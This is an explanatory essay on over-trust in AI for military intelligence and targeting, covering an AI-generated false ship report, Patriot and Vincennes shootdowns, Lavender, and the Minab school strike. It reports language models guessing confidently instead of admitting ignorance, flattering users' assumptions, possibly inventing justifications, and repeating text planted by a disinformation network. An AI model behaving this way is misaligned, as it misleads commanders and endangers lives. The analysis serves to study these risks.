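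Readers trust the format of an intelligence report because of the work that normally goes into one. The US Office of the Director of National Intelligence sets standards for that work in *Intelligence Community Directive 203* (2015). Analysts must describe how credible their sources are, explain their uncertainty and keep evidence apart from assumptions and judgements. The directive also defines words of probability numerically, so that "likely" means a chance of 55% to 80%.

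An AI that has learned the style of intelligence reports can write "likely" or "with high confidence" because such phrases usually appear at that point. The reader then takes the phrase for an analyst's considered estimate, although nobody has made one. The public record doesn't show whether the ship report contained such phrases or any source notes.

Source notes can also disappear gradually, without anyone inventing anything. In the following made-up example, each version is a plausible summary of the one before:

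| Stage | Wording | What the reader has lost |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept | An unidentified speaker mentions "special parts"; translation uncertain | Nothing |
| Chatbot's summary | Intercepts refer to special parts on board | The unknown speaker and the doubtful translation |
| Formatted report | Signals intelligence indicates specialised components | The fact that this is somebody's remark |
| Commander's briefing | The ship is carrying nuclear components | Every sign of doubt |

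Human staffs shorten documents in the same way, but someone who read the intercept can still remember that the translation was doubtful when the commander asks. If software did the reading, perhaps nobody in the room can answer. Asking the chatbot is a poor substitute because it may make up a justification.

### Why a model states a guess as firmly as a fact

A language model writes by repeatedly calculating a probability for each possible next word, or piece of a word, and selecting one. It does this whether or not its training or the documents it was given contain the answer. Suppose a model has written "The container holds parts for" and gives "centrifuges" a probability of 40%, "water pumps" 35% and everything else 25%. If it selects "centrifuges", the reader sees a plain statement that the container holds parts for centrifuges, with no sign that the model gave the other options a combined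 probability of 60%. The model then writes further sentences that fit the word it selected.

Those percentages are invented, and they measure how likely a word is to come next, which differs from how likely a claim is to be true. A model can also write "I don't know", and whether it does depends largely on how its developers trained it.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual tests of AI models encourage guessing. Most give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A model with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average if it guesses and none if it declines to answer. Developers who want high scores will end up with models that guess, just as a sensible student answers every question on a multiple-choice exam that doesn't penalize wrong answers.

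A penalty for wrong answers would change this. Suppose the test should reward an answer only when the chance p of its being right is above some threshold t. Kalai and colleagues propose deducting t / (1 − t) points for each wrong answer, so that the expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

This is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. The penalty is one point at a threshold of 50% and nine points at 90%. A claim that could send armed troops aboard a foreign ship surely needs a threshold closer to 90%, but a model trained for ordinary test scores has learned to answer as if mistakes carried no penalty.

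Leading models now differ widely in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests AI models, measures this with a test of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. Among the questions a model failed to answer correctly, the firm calculates how often it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The other rates below come from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026).

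These rates are easy to misread as the share of all answers that are wrong. The last two columns show what the rates would mean if each of the four models knew the answers to 70 of 100 questions, a figure invented to make the models comparable.

| Model | Guesses when it does not know | Wrong answers per 100 questions | Share of its answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | 59% | About 18 | 20% |
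| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 50% | 15 | 18% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 11% | About 3 | 5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | About 1 | 2% |

Of two models with the same knowledge, one would give a wrong answer 20% of the time and the other 2%. An officer who switched from the second to the first couldn't tell the difference from the style of the answers. A low guessing rate doesn't prove skill, though, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero.

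None of these rates applies directly to the Chinese ship incident, which happened months before the tests and involved a chatbot nobody has identified. That chatbot also had intelligence documents to draw on. The right documents can prevent some guesses, but a model can still guess at what they leave out.

### Two reports from one model

The traditional protection against a bad report is to check it against several sources. After the ship story appeared, Tian Feng, the former dean of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, told the state newspaper Global Times that this discipline should be kept (Feng, 2026, *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*). Such checks work only if the sources can be wrong independently of one another.

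In a hypothetical group of 1,000 suspicious ships, 100 carry nuclear components. Before any report, the chance that a particular ship carries them is 10%. A source examines every ship and is right 90% of the time, both when the components are there and when they are not. It correctly flags 90 of the 100 ships that carry components and mistakenly flags 90 of the 900 that don't. A flagged ship therefore has a 50% chance of carrying them.

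A second source, equally accurate and independent of the first, examines the 180 flagged ships. It flags 81 of the 90 guilty ships but only 9 of the 90 innocent ones, so the chance that a ship flagged by both sources is guilty rises to 90%. If the second report instead comes from the same model working from the same information, it repeats the first report's mistakes along with its correct answers. All 180 ships remain flagged, and the chance stays at 50%.

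| Evidence | Guilty ships flagged | Innocent ships flagged | Chance that a flagged ship is guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| A second, independent report | 81 | 9 | 90% |
| A second report from the same model | 90 | 90 | 50% |

A commander who mistakes the repeated report for independent confirmation believes the odds are nine to one when they are even. This is over-trust, even though the commander has correctly estimated each report's accuracy.

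Real cases often fall somewhere in between. If the second report merely repeats the first in a share c of cases, and is independent in the rest, the chance after two matching reports is

(0.9 + 0.1c) / (1 + c)

This gives 90% with no copying, 63% if half the reports are copies, and 50% with complete copying. Even partial copying therefore removes most of the second report's value, and a commander usually doesn't know what share of the reports are copies.

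Checking an answer with a different model helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models tended to make more similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

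Two AI tools in a headquarters may run on the same model. Ornedo reports that a former senior US official told CNN the government's internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". If that is right, an analyst who checks a commercial chatbot's answer on a secure government system might be asking the same model twice.

False confirmation can also come from within a single report. The ship report drew on public information and signals intelligence. If neither pointed to nuclear components until the chatbot connected them, the chatbot was the only source for the claim, but a reader could easily have thought that two kinds of evidence supported it. Once a false report circulates, other analysts' AI tools may retrieve it from a database and cite it as evidence. Intelligence officers call this *circular reporting*, and it long predates AI.

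News coverage of the ship has the same weakness. Ynet, The Straits Times, Slashdot and the rest all took the story from CNN, so they don't independently confirm it. CNN's four sources are better evidence than the retellings, although some of those sources may have learned the details from the same colleagues. Copying has also introduced a mistake. According to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*, a special operations analyst discovered that AI had generated the report. CNN reported that the analyst had put the report together and that officials discovered AI had generated it.

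The result also depends on the 10% starting figure. If only one suspicious ship in 1,000 carried nuclear components, a single report from the same source would raise the chance to 0.9%, and two independent reports would raise it to 7.5%. Nobody outside the military knows how suspicious this ship already was. But for any claim this unusual, even a fairly accurate source will mostly raise false alarms.

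### Models that agree with their user

An analyst who already suspects a ship may ask a chatbot whether its cargo fits a nuclear weapons programme, a question that invites a yes. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of the models' answers, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. As a result, models tend to tell users what they want to hear, which is known as *sycophancy*.

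*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found sycophancy in all five of the AI assistants it tested. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a factual question, one model's accuracy fell by as much as 27%. Developers have since replaced those models, but *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 newer ones and found that they endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did.

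Cheng and colleagues also ran experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got sycophantic answers became more convinced that they were in the right, rated the answers as better, and trusted the model more. Personal conflicts differ greatly from intelligence analysis, where a model has documents to work from and the question has a right answer. But the result suggests that users may not see agreement as a warning sign, and that their satisfaction with a model is a bad measure of its accuracy.

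In the example of the 1,000 ships, a leading question could make the model's answer much weaker evidence of guilt. Suppose the model still flags 90 of the 100 guilty ships, but the analyst's hint makes it flag 60% of the 900 innocent ships instead of 10%. It then flags 540 innocent ships, and a flag raises the chance of guilt from 10% to only about 14%, compared with 50% after a neutral question.

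The commander sees only the answer "yes." To judge how far to trust it, he or she would need to know how the analyst worded the question, and a finished report rarely includes that. In the ship case, nobody has made the question public, so sycophancy is only a possible cause of the error.

### Bad intelligence before AI

Armed forces acted on bad intelligence long before chatbots existed. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US government said that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. The claim rested largely on one Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. Many experienced people handled the claim, and it appeared in polished documents. Human analysts also lose source notes, repeat one another and tell superiors what they want to hear.

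Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, accepts the point. She worked in Air Force intelligence early in her career, and told Keating that there had always been bad intelligence officers. In her view, they leave out the uncertainty in their data and don't ask where it came from. AI makes this worse because it makes it easier for officers to be confident and harder for them to see where the data came from.

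The objection is right that the ship report, written by an analyst at a special operations command, doesn't prove AI makes intelligence worse. Proving that would require comparing error rates in reports written with and without AI, and no such figures are public. AI may well prevent mistakes, for instance by finding a contradictory document that a tired analyst would have missed. Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, said in August 2026 that faster analysis with AI was making previously impossible missions possible, according to Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (2026).

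AI clearly makes it easier to produce a convincing report. One of CNN's sources, quoted by Ornedo, said that AI "allows you to get to a bad idea faster". An analyst who writes a report from the original documents has a chance to notice weak evidence, and colleagues who help have a chance to object. With a chatbot, one person can go from a question to a formatted report without either check.

When reports take less effort to write, offices also write more of them. Suppose an office writes 100 reports a week and 2% are seriously wrong. With AI, it writes 500 and only 1% are seriously wrong. The average report is better, but the number of bad ones rises from two a week to five. If the office can still review only 100 reports a week, chosen at random, about four of the five bad ones will go out unreviewed.

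The figures are invented, but a memo quoted by The Jerusalem Post shows that the Pentagon wants everyone who works for it to have leading AI models. Schuler notes that the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI require systems to be traceable, but different parts of the military use different systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying AI output.

Human analysts also make different mistakes from one another, and AI may reduce that variety. Because their blind spots differ, one analyst will sometimes notice what another has missed. If they all rely on the same model, every report they write shares its weaknesses. Curveball's lies spread because many analysts depended on one man, but some of the people who dealt with him had doubts that others could have heeded. A model that thousands of analysts consult could introduce the same error into reports by different analysts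 on unrelated subjects, and the commander would have no obvious way to see that it came from a single source.

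## What part over-reliance has played in mistaken strikes

Officials found the error about the Chinese ship before anyone boarded it, but in other cases people died before anyone noticed the mistake. Over-reliance on a machine can cause a mistaken strike, but so can wrong data, rules that accept a high risk to civilians, and earlier decisions about staffing and training. One way to separate over-reliance from the other causes is to ask whether the strike would still have happened if everyone had trusted the system exactly as much as its accuracy warranted.

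### Patriot missiles in Iraq, 2003

The US Army's Patriot air defence system tracks objects by radar, classifies them, and can fire at those it classifies as threats with or without a person's approval. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft. The system classified a British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, and both crew members died. Ten days later, it classified an American F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, and the pilot died.

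Kahn and colleagues, in their work on automation bias, blame the Army's habits more than the individual Patriot crews. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default because crews have very little time to stop a ballistic missile. Critics said the training consisted of rote drills and gave crews little practice in judgement. Patriot also had a good reputation from the 1991 Gulf War. Crews learned to react quickly and trust the system "without question".

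That reputation was a poor basis for trust. In 1992 the US Congress's auditors found strong evidence that Patriot had destroyed a warhead in only about 9% of its Gulf War engagements. Crews could have learned little about how well the system recognised friendly aircraft, even from a perfect record against missiles.

In some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode, so a person had to confirm the engagement. Someone did, but the approval added no real check.

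In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance. It counted nine ballistic missile attacks in the areas Patriot defended, and about 41,000 flights by allied aircraft. With so many friendly aircraft, even a very accurate system produces a worrying share of false alarms. If it recognised all nine missiles and mistook only one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would give about four false warnings and nine correct ones, so 31% of its missile warnings would be wrong. A crew that treated every warning as almost certainly correct would be trusting the system too much, even though it classified about 99.99% of aircraft correctly.

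The board attributed the accidents to a series of human and technical failures, including flaws in Patriot's displays, software and operating rules. Over-reliance was an important factor, because a crew that doubted the classification might have held fire. But a crew that believes a missile is coming has little time to question the classification, and hesitating over a real missile could kill the people the crew is protecting. Much of the responsibility therefore lies with the Army, which chose the default mode and designed the training.

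### USS Vincennes, 1988

In July 1988 the US Navy cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's combat system, Aegis, works much like Patriot, but Kahn and colleagues explain that the Navy trained its crews to put human judgement first. Several qualified sailors help identify each radar track, even when the system could do it alone.

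This time the system was right. Its data showed a civilian aircraft climbing after take-off, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending as if to attack. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, and intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend. A year earlier, an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, USS Stark.

Over-reliance on Aegis explains none of these deaths. Its data alone would have given the captain good reason to hold fire. But the crew seem to have misread the data under stress, and the captain relied on what they told him. This isn't a clear case of algorithm aversion either, because the crew don't seem to have considered the data and rejected it.

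The two services had different attitudes to automation, but both encouraged crews to fire when in doubt. A 1991 Navy training manual warned that the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft could malfunction, but it also told sailors to assume that a contact was an enemy if time was short and the correct signal did not come. A crew following that rule could distrust its equipment and still treat an airliner as hostile.

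### Lavender in Gaza

Lavender is an Israeli system that marked people in Gaza as suspected members of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. The Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine described it in April 2024, based on interviews with six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. According to Keating, the magazine reported that personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender's decisions early in the war, despite evidence that it was wrong as much as 10% of the time.

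The magazine's sources said that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 people. Officers often spent about 20 seconds on each one before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The 10% error rate came from a manual check of several hundred cases. If it held for the whole list, about 3,700 people would have been wrongly marked, though not everyone on the list was attacked.

The Israeli military disputed this account and denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently and confirm that an attack was lawful. Records of how long analysts spent on each target and how often they rejected targets could settle much of the dispute, but the military has not published them.

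Even if the officers' account is accurate, over-reliance may not be the best explanation for the mistaken strikes. Some of them said the army treated mistakes statistically and did not aim for zero errors. If so, commanders approved of the pace because they had accepted the error rate that came with it, not because they overestimated Lavender's accuracy, and telling them that it was wrong 10% of the time would have changed nothing.

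Approving every name at 90% accuracy makes sense only to someone who thinks killing one wrong person is at most nine times as bad as letting one militant go. A commander can make that judgement about the value of lives while trusting the software exactly as much as its accuracy warrants. An individual analyst could still over-rely on the system, for example by assuming a particular name was correct when the file contained evidence against it.

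The rules on civilian deaths probably mattered more than misidentification. The officers said that the army allowed strikes expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant, and that it often attacked people at home. Suppose 100 such strikes each killed the marked person and five bystanders, and ten of the marked people were not militants. The strikes would kill 510 people who were not militants. Perfect identification would prevent ten strikes and save 60 of those people. The other 450 would still die in strikes on correctly identified militants. The number of bystanders is invented, but with any figure much above zero, most of the deaths would come from the rules rather than from misidentification.

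### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Airwars (2026), which records civilian deaths in war, counted at least 157 dead, most of them children, and at least 95 wounded. A UN mission also reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media gave a higher toll of 168 children and 14 adults.

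The school building once belonged to a naval base of the Revolutionary Guard, part of Iran's armed forces. Just Security reports that a fence separated it from the base between 2013 and 2016, but that the US Defense Intelligence Agency kept listing the building as a military target. By 2026 the school had its own website.

The US military had several opportunities to correct the mistake. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a Los Angeles Times report on the outdated databases. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, summarises a Bloomberg investigation that drew on officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon review. Together they give this sequence:

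| Opportunity to catch the error | What happened |
|---|---|
| A satellite image from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings | The target database stays the same |
| An analyst notices the changes in 2019 and records them | The note goes into a tool with no link to the target database |
| Staff review the building several times | Nobody updates its entry |
| Specialists in preventing civilian harm can examine targets before a strike | Central Command's team has shrunk from ten people to one, and no specialist reviews the site |
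| Commanders can request an optional check of the intelligence behind a target | It is unclear whether anyone did |
| Staff prepare the target in Maven | Maven does not flag the old or inconsistent intelligence |

The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entries. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. The New York Times (2026) reports that Iran's navy had not been a priority for the Defense Intelligence Agency, which concentrated on Iranian missiles, China and North Korea.

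### What Maven contributed

According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the school site as a target. In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited former officers and others familiar with the campaign who blamed the people who had built the target lists. They said that the site had probably been on a list that the US compiled over decades, and that the military mostly used AI to identify unknown or moving targets. Both accounts could be true, because Maven could have recommended a site that people had already put on the list.

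heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* gives a similar explanation, in which Maven took over the wrong classification and nobody verified it. On this account, Maven passed on a human error and may have made it look more current than it was.

Albergotti argues that more AI might have saved the children, since software could have compared old and new satellite images or found the school through an internet search. This is plausible because reviewers had missed public information that software could have searched for in seconds. But someone would have had to ask for such a search or build it into the process.

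The clearest sign of over-reliance is Bloomberg's report, summarised by Erfan, that some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. When no warning appeared, they apparently assumed the data were sound, which would be an omission error. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". If that is right, the staff were relying on a check that Maven didn't perform. Palantir also said there was no evidence that its software had caused the strike.

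It is less certain that staff would have caught the error if they had not expected the software to help. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Maven had cut the time needed to build and check target lists from hours to minutes. Staff would still have had very little time, an outdated database, and only one civilian-harm specialist at their headquarters. ProPublica also reported that the Pentagon had sidelined its plan to reduce civilian deaths.

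Over-reliance was therefore probably one cause among several, and the wrong database entry came first. Vedomosti's *в США выявили цепочку ошибок, приведших к удару по школе в Иране* (2026) likewise lists excessive trust in AI alongside outdated intelligence and late updates to satellite images. Erfan, a commentator hostile to the Trump administration, blames AI in a headline that goes further than the findings described beneath it. Both rely on Bloomberg, so their agreement does not confirm Bloomberg's account.

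The Pentagon's findings could confirm or correct it. In May, the head of Central Command said that the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). CNN reported, in a story carried by KEYT, that Central Command had received the findings in April, and that an official blamed the delay on the need to examine failures going back years. The Pentagon had still not published them in late October. That month David Petraeus, a retired general, said he believed that a human had made the final decision. He may well be right, but that person could still have relied too much on Maven.

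### The changes to Maven

After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, according to reports from September 2026. They check for facts that would rule the target out and for inconsistencies that human reviewers have missed. Staff may now have more reason to expect Maven to warn them about a bad entry, but how much more depends on how many it catches, and that figure isn't public.

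The new check could also make people less careful. Suppose staff who review targets thoroughly catch 60% of outdated entries, and the software catches 70%. If their misses are independent, only 12% of outdated entries (0.4 × 0.3) get past both, so together they catch 88%. If staff stop looking because they rely on the software, the figure falls to 70%. If the software catches only 50% and staff stop looking, the military is worse off than it was with thorough human review alone.

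### How one error repeats across many targets

The number of mistaken strikes depends on the number of targets as well as the error rate. If n targets a day each have an independent chance e of being wrong, the expected number of mistakes is n × e, and the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ.

| Error rate | Wrong targets a day, at 10 targets | Chance of at least one | Wrong targets a day, at 1,000 targets | Chance of at least one |
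|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 1% | 1 | 63% |
| 1% | 0.1 | 10% | 10 | Over 99.9% |
| 10% | 1 | 65% | 100 | Over 99.9% |

At a 1% error rate, a staff that handles 10 targets a day makes about one mistake every ten days, while a staff that handles 1,000 makes about ten a day. The faster staff would need an error rate 100 times lower to make no more mistakes a day than the slower one.

This comparison is unfair to the faster staff if both staffs would eventually strike the same targets. At an error rate of 1%, striking 13,000 targets produces 130 mistakes whether it takes 38 days or several years. Speed then increases the number of mistakes only if it adds targets, weakens checking, or leaves less time to learn from earlier mistakes.

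The war against Iran suggests how little time there may be to learn from a mistaken strike. KEYT reports that a week after the Minab strike, evidence was emerging that outdated intelligence had contributed to it. US Central Command had hit 5,500 targets by 11 March, less than two weeks into the war, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). At 10 targets a day, US forces would have struck 70 in the week after Minab. If other entries in the database were equally old, staff could have acted on many of them before anyone traced the first mistake to its source.

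Reviewers also check less thoroughly when they have to work faster. Suppose 5% of a system's recommendations are wrong, and reviewers with enough time catch 80% of the wrong ones. At 10 recommendations a day, an average of 0.5 are wrong and 0.1 get through. At 1,000 a day, 50 are wrong. If approval has become routine and reviewers catch only 10% of those, 45 get through. The staff handles 100 times as many recommendations but approves 450 times as many wrong ones, although the software is no less accurate.

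The calculations so far assume that each mistake is independent, but one fault can affect many targets at once. A detection model that misclassifies water tankers as missile launchers may do so with every tanker, and an old database may mislabel every building that has changed use since the last update.

Shared faults can also make a system look safer than it is. Suppose two systems each handle 1,000 targets a day and make an average of ten mistakes. In the first, the mistakes are independent, so most days have between about 4 and 16. The second makes none on nine days out of ten, but on the tenth a shared fault mislabels 100 targets. Officers who use the second system will usually see a perfect record for days at a time. By the day the fault appears, they may be approving targets routinely and pass all 100.

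Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to figures published in 2024 and reported by Air Force Times. At those rates, an analyst who accepted every label from the software would mislabel about 400 of 1,000 objects instead of 160. These figures don't give the error rate for strikes, because staff check a detection further before anyone fires. The software has also probably improved since then.

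Faster targeting may not bring enough military benefit to justify the extra mistakes. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, quotes Steven Feldstein, a former US official, as saying that leaders have confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. Nearly nine months after the first strikes, Iran was still attacking US forces in the region. A commander could be right about every target and still over-trust the system by assuming that a longer list of good targets is a good plan.

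### How an enemy can exploit trust in a system

So far, the errors have been accidents. An enemy who knows how a system works, and knows that commanders usually follow it, can cause errors deliberately. It can build decoy launchers so that the other side wastes missiles on them, and disguise real launchers so that the system doesn't mark them. It could also plant false signals at a civilian building to provoke a strike that turns world opinion against the side that carried it out.

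Deception can sharply reduce a system's accuracy overnight, even if its software is unchanged. Suppose a model detects 45 of the 50 real launchers in an area and raises five false alarms, so 90% of its detections are correct. The enemy then sets out 60 decoys, and 45 of them fool the model. It now makes 95 detections, of which only 45, or 47%, are correct. A commander who still expects 90% of them to be correct is relying on an outdated record.

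Ordinary testing gives little protection, because testers usually measure performance on typical cases, while an enemy looks for cases the system gets wrong. The AI in the invented headquarters did badly in unusual situations, so a clever enemy would make most situations unusual.

In Holbrook's drone experiment, random advice from a robot lowered the students' accuracy from 72% to about 63%. An enemy could have done more damage by making the robot give the wrong answer every time. The robot would then have disputed every right answer and confirmed every wrong one. If the students had again given up about 53% of the right answers it disputed, only about 34% of their final answers would have been right. This is close to the worst case, because few enemies could control every piece of advice.

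There is good evidence that deception works on armies and, separately, that it works on AI systems. In August 2022 the Washington Post reported Ukrainian officials' claims that wooden replicas of American rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. Russian drone operators apparently saw the replicas and passed on their positions, which shows that decoys can fool people without any AI involved.

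The defence analyst Paul Scharre describes a test in which US Marines tried to approach a robot whose AI had learned to detect people from images of them walking. Two Marines somersaulted towards it, two hid under a cardboard box, and another disguised himself as a fir tree. The robot detected none of them. A human guard would surely have noticed a moving cardboard box, so tricks that fool a model may be obvious to a person. This is a strong reason to have people check the images, but their checks help only if they look at the parts where the system has detected nothing.

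Language models have a different weakness, because an enemy can publish text for them to find. In 2025 NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots on false claims spread by Pravda, a pro-Russian network of websites. The chatbots repeated the claims about a third of the time. NewsGuard chose its questions to match the network's claims, so the rate for ordinary questions would be lower. But few sources cover a particular ship or building, so if an intelligence analyst asks a chatbot about one, a handful of planted pages could supply the answer.

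There is little public evidence that an enemy has deceived a military AI in order to exploit a commander's trust in it. Armies have good reasons to hide such cases, whether they carried out the deception or fell for it. An enemy could also exploit distrust, because a commander who automatically rejects the system's advice is as predictable as one who automatically accepts it. The enemy could trigger false alarms until commanders ignored the system, and then attack.

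## Advice in a crisis or on nuclear use, where no track record exists

Commanders can learn how far to trust a system from how often it has been right, but there is almost no such record for crises between nuclear powers. League and Dawson (2026), analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, point out in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that nobody has fought a war in which both sides used nuclear weapons, so there are no data on how leaders decide in one. They add that running one model a thousand times doesn't make up for the missing data, because every run has the same bias.

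Crises that stop short of war provide evidence of an AI's reliability only slowly. Suppose one AI gives the right recommendation in 90% of crises and another in 60%. Eight right recommendations in a row would be about 26 times as likely from the better AI (1.5⁸), which is good evidence that a commander is using that one. But eight serious crises could take decades to occur, and developers replace their models far sooner.

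Building a track record also requires knowing which recommendations were right. If an AI advises a show of force and the enemy then doesn't attack, the threat may have worked, or the enemy may never have intended to attack. Only the enemy's leaders know what they intended, and even they don't know what would have happened without the show of force.

In *From Reliability to Fit*, a US Army War College commentary, Pfaff (2026) argues that even the outcome may not show whether advice was good. A plan that failed may still have been the best one available, and one that succeeded may have rested on a coincidence in the data. Pfaff borrows the economists John Kay and Mervyn King's distinction between puzzles, which have a right answer that more data can help to find, and mysteries, which have no objectively correct solution.

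### What an alarm means when attacks are rare

Warnings of attack are a partial exception, because years of quiet days show how often a system raises false alarms. They do not show how likely an attack is, and the meaning of an alarm depends on both. If a is the chance of an attack on a given day, f is the chance of a false alarm on a day without one, and the system never misses an attack, then

chance that an alarm means attack = a / (a + (1 − a) × f)

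Suppose that on any given day the chance of an attack is one in a million and the chance of a false alarm is one in ten thousand. In a million days, or about 2,700 years, there would be one real attack and about 100 false alarms. Only about 1% of alarms would therefore be real. A commander who hears that the system is right on 99.99% of quiet days could easily think an alarm is 99.99% certain to be real.

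The answer changes greatly with the assumptions, all of them invented:

| Chance of attack that day | Chance of a false alarm | Chance that an alarm means attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 9% |

The last two rows represent a crisis, in which an attack is much more likely. The same alarm is then far more likely to be correct, unless the crisis also makes false alarms more common, for example because more aircraft and missiles are on the move. A commander cannot measure the chance of attack on a particular day, and so still has to make most of the judgement even when the alarm has been perfectly tested.

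A 1% chance of nuclear attack is still about 10,000 times the usual risk, so ignoring the alarm would be reckless. The sensible response is to look for independent evidence. Suppose a second sensor also never misses an attack and gives a false alarm one time in a hundred. If it sounds an alarm too, the chance of attack rises from 1% to about 50%, while no alarm would rule an attack out.

### Stanislav Petrov's decision

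In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning computer reported an American missile launch. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that the alarm was false and did not report an attack to his superiors. Keating notes that some people credit him with saving the world. Petrov later explained that the computer had reported only five missiles, too few for a first strike, and that ground radar had not confirmed them.

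Petrov's decision shows what a person can add to a warning system. He used knowledge that the computer did not, such as what a real first strike would probably look like, and he compared its report with a separate source. He was also free to disbelieve the report. If the alarm had automatically triggered the next step, his doubts would have made no difference.

Stanislav Petrov's correct decision in 1983 to report a missile warning as a false alarm doesn't show that human judgement is reliable. Another officer might have passed the warning on. People remember Petrov because the alarm was false, and an officer with the same doubts during a real attack would have made a terrible mistake. One good outcome isn't enough to tell whether a person or a machine showed sound judgement or was lucky. The crew of USS Vincennes had correct data from their combat system and still mistook an airliner for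 an attacker.

Petrov also had an easier task in one respect than a commander with an AI adviser would have. His alarm came without an explanation, and he could compare it with the radar and with his own idea of a first strike. A modern system might combine the satellite and radar data itself and fluently explain why an enemy would begin with five missiles. The commander would then have less independent evidence to challenge it with.

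### The case for following a plan nobody understands

Some military writers worry less about over-trust than about commanders rejecting advice that is better than their own judgement. *Alien Oracles* (Hill and Blair, 2025) begins with an example from the American Civil War. In 1863 General Ulysses S. Grant planned to take Vicksburg by marching deep into enemy territory without a supply line. General William Tecumseh Sherman, a very able commander, expected a disaster but followed orders, and Vicksburg fell.

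Hill and Blair expect AI to put commanders in Sherman's position. AI can examine far more possibilities than a staff can, and by playing against itself it can find strategies that no human has tried. AlphaZero surpassed the best human play in chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi within hours, using unorthodox strategies. An earlier program, AlphaGo, made a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a mistake but that proved pivotal. Hill and Blair argue that the more original a plan is, the harder it will be for a commander to follow the reasoning. An explanation from the AI may not help, because it can be plausible and still have little to do with how the AI reached its answer.

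If they are right, a commander who accepts only plans that make sense will reject the ones where the AI could help most, and may lose to an enemy who accepts such plans. This is a serious argument, since a chess player who overrules a modern chess program because its move looks odd is usually wrong.

A chess player has good grounds for trusting a program like AlphaZero, which learned from millions of games with fixed rules, each ending in a win, a loss or a draw. AlphaGo won the game in which it played a strange move against Lee Sedol, so experts had a result to help them reassess the move. In war, the enemy can do things that no rulebook lists, and people disagree about what counts as winning and how many lives it is worth. An AI could play millions of simulated wars, but it would learn what wins in the simulation, which may not win a real war.

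Even a very good record would not justify following every strange plan. Suppose an AI produces 100 plans, of which 95 are good. Ninety of the good plans look sensible to the commander, but the other five are so brilliant that the commander can't see why they would work. The five bad plans look wrong too. The AI is right 95% of the time, but only half of the plans that look wrong to the commander are good, and the commander can't fall back on personal knowledge of the adviser, as Sherman could with Grant.

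Unlike AlphaZero, the language models that staffs now use learn largely from human writing, and sometimes they appear to repeat it. When League and Dawson had models play Napoleonic wargames, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game.

Hill and Blair accept that trust has to be earned, and propose to earn it by comparing several independently developed AIs. If the AIs agree, the plan goes to the commander, and if they disagree, people investigate. Artillery units similarly calculate firing data twice and fire only if the results match. However, a firing calculation has a right answer, and two language models that are both wrong often make the same mistake. Comparing AIs could also reject the most original plans, because the other AIs might not find them.

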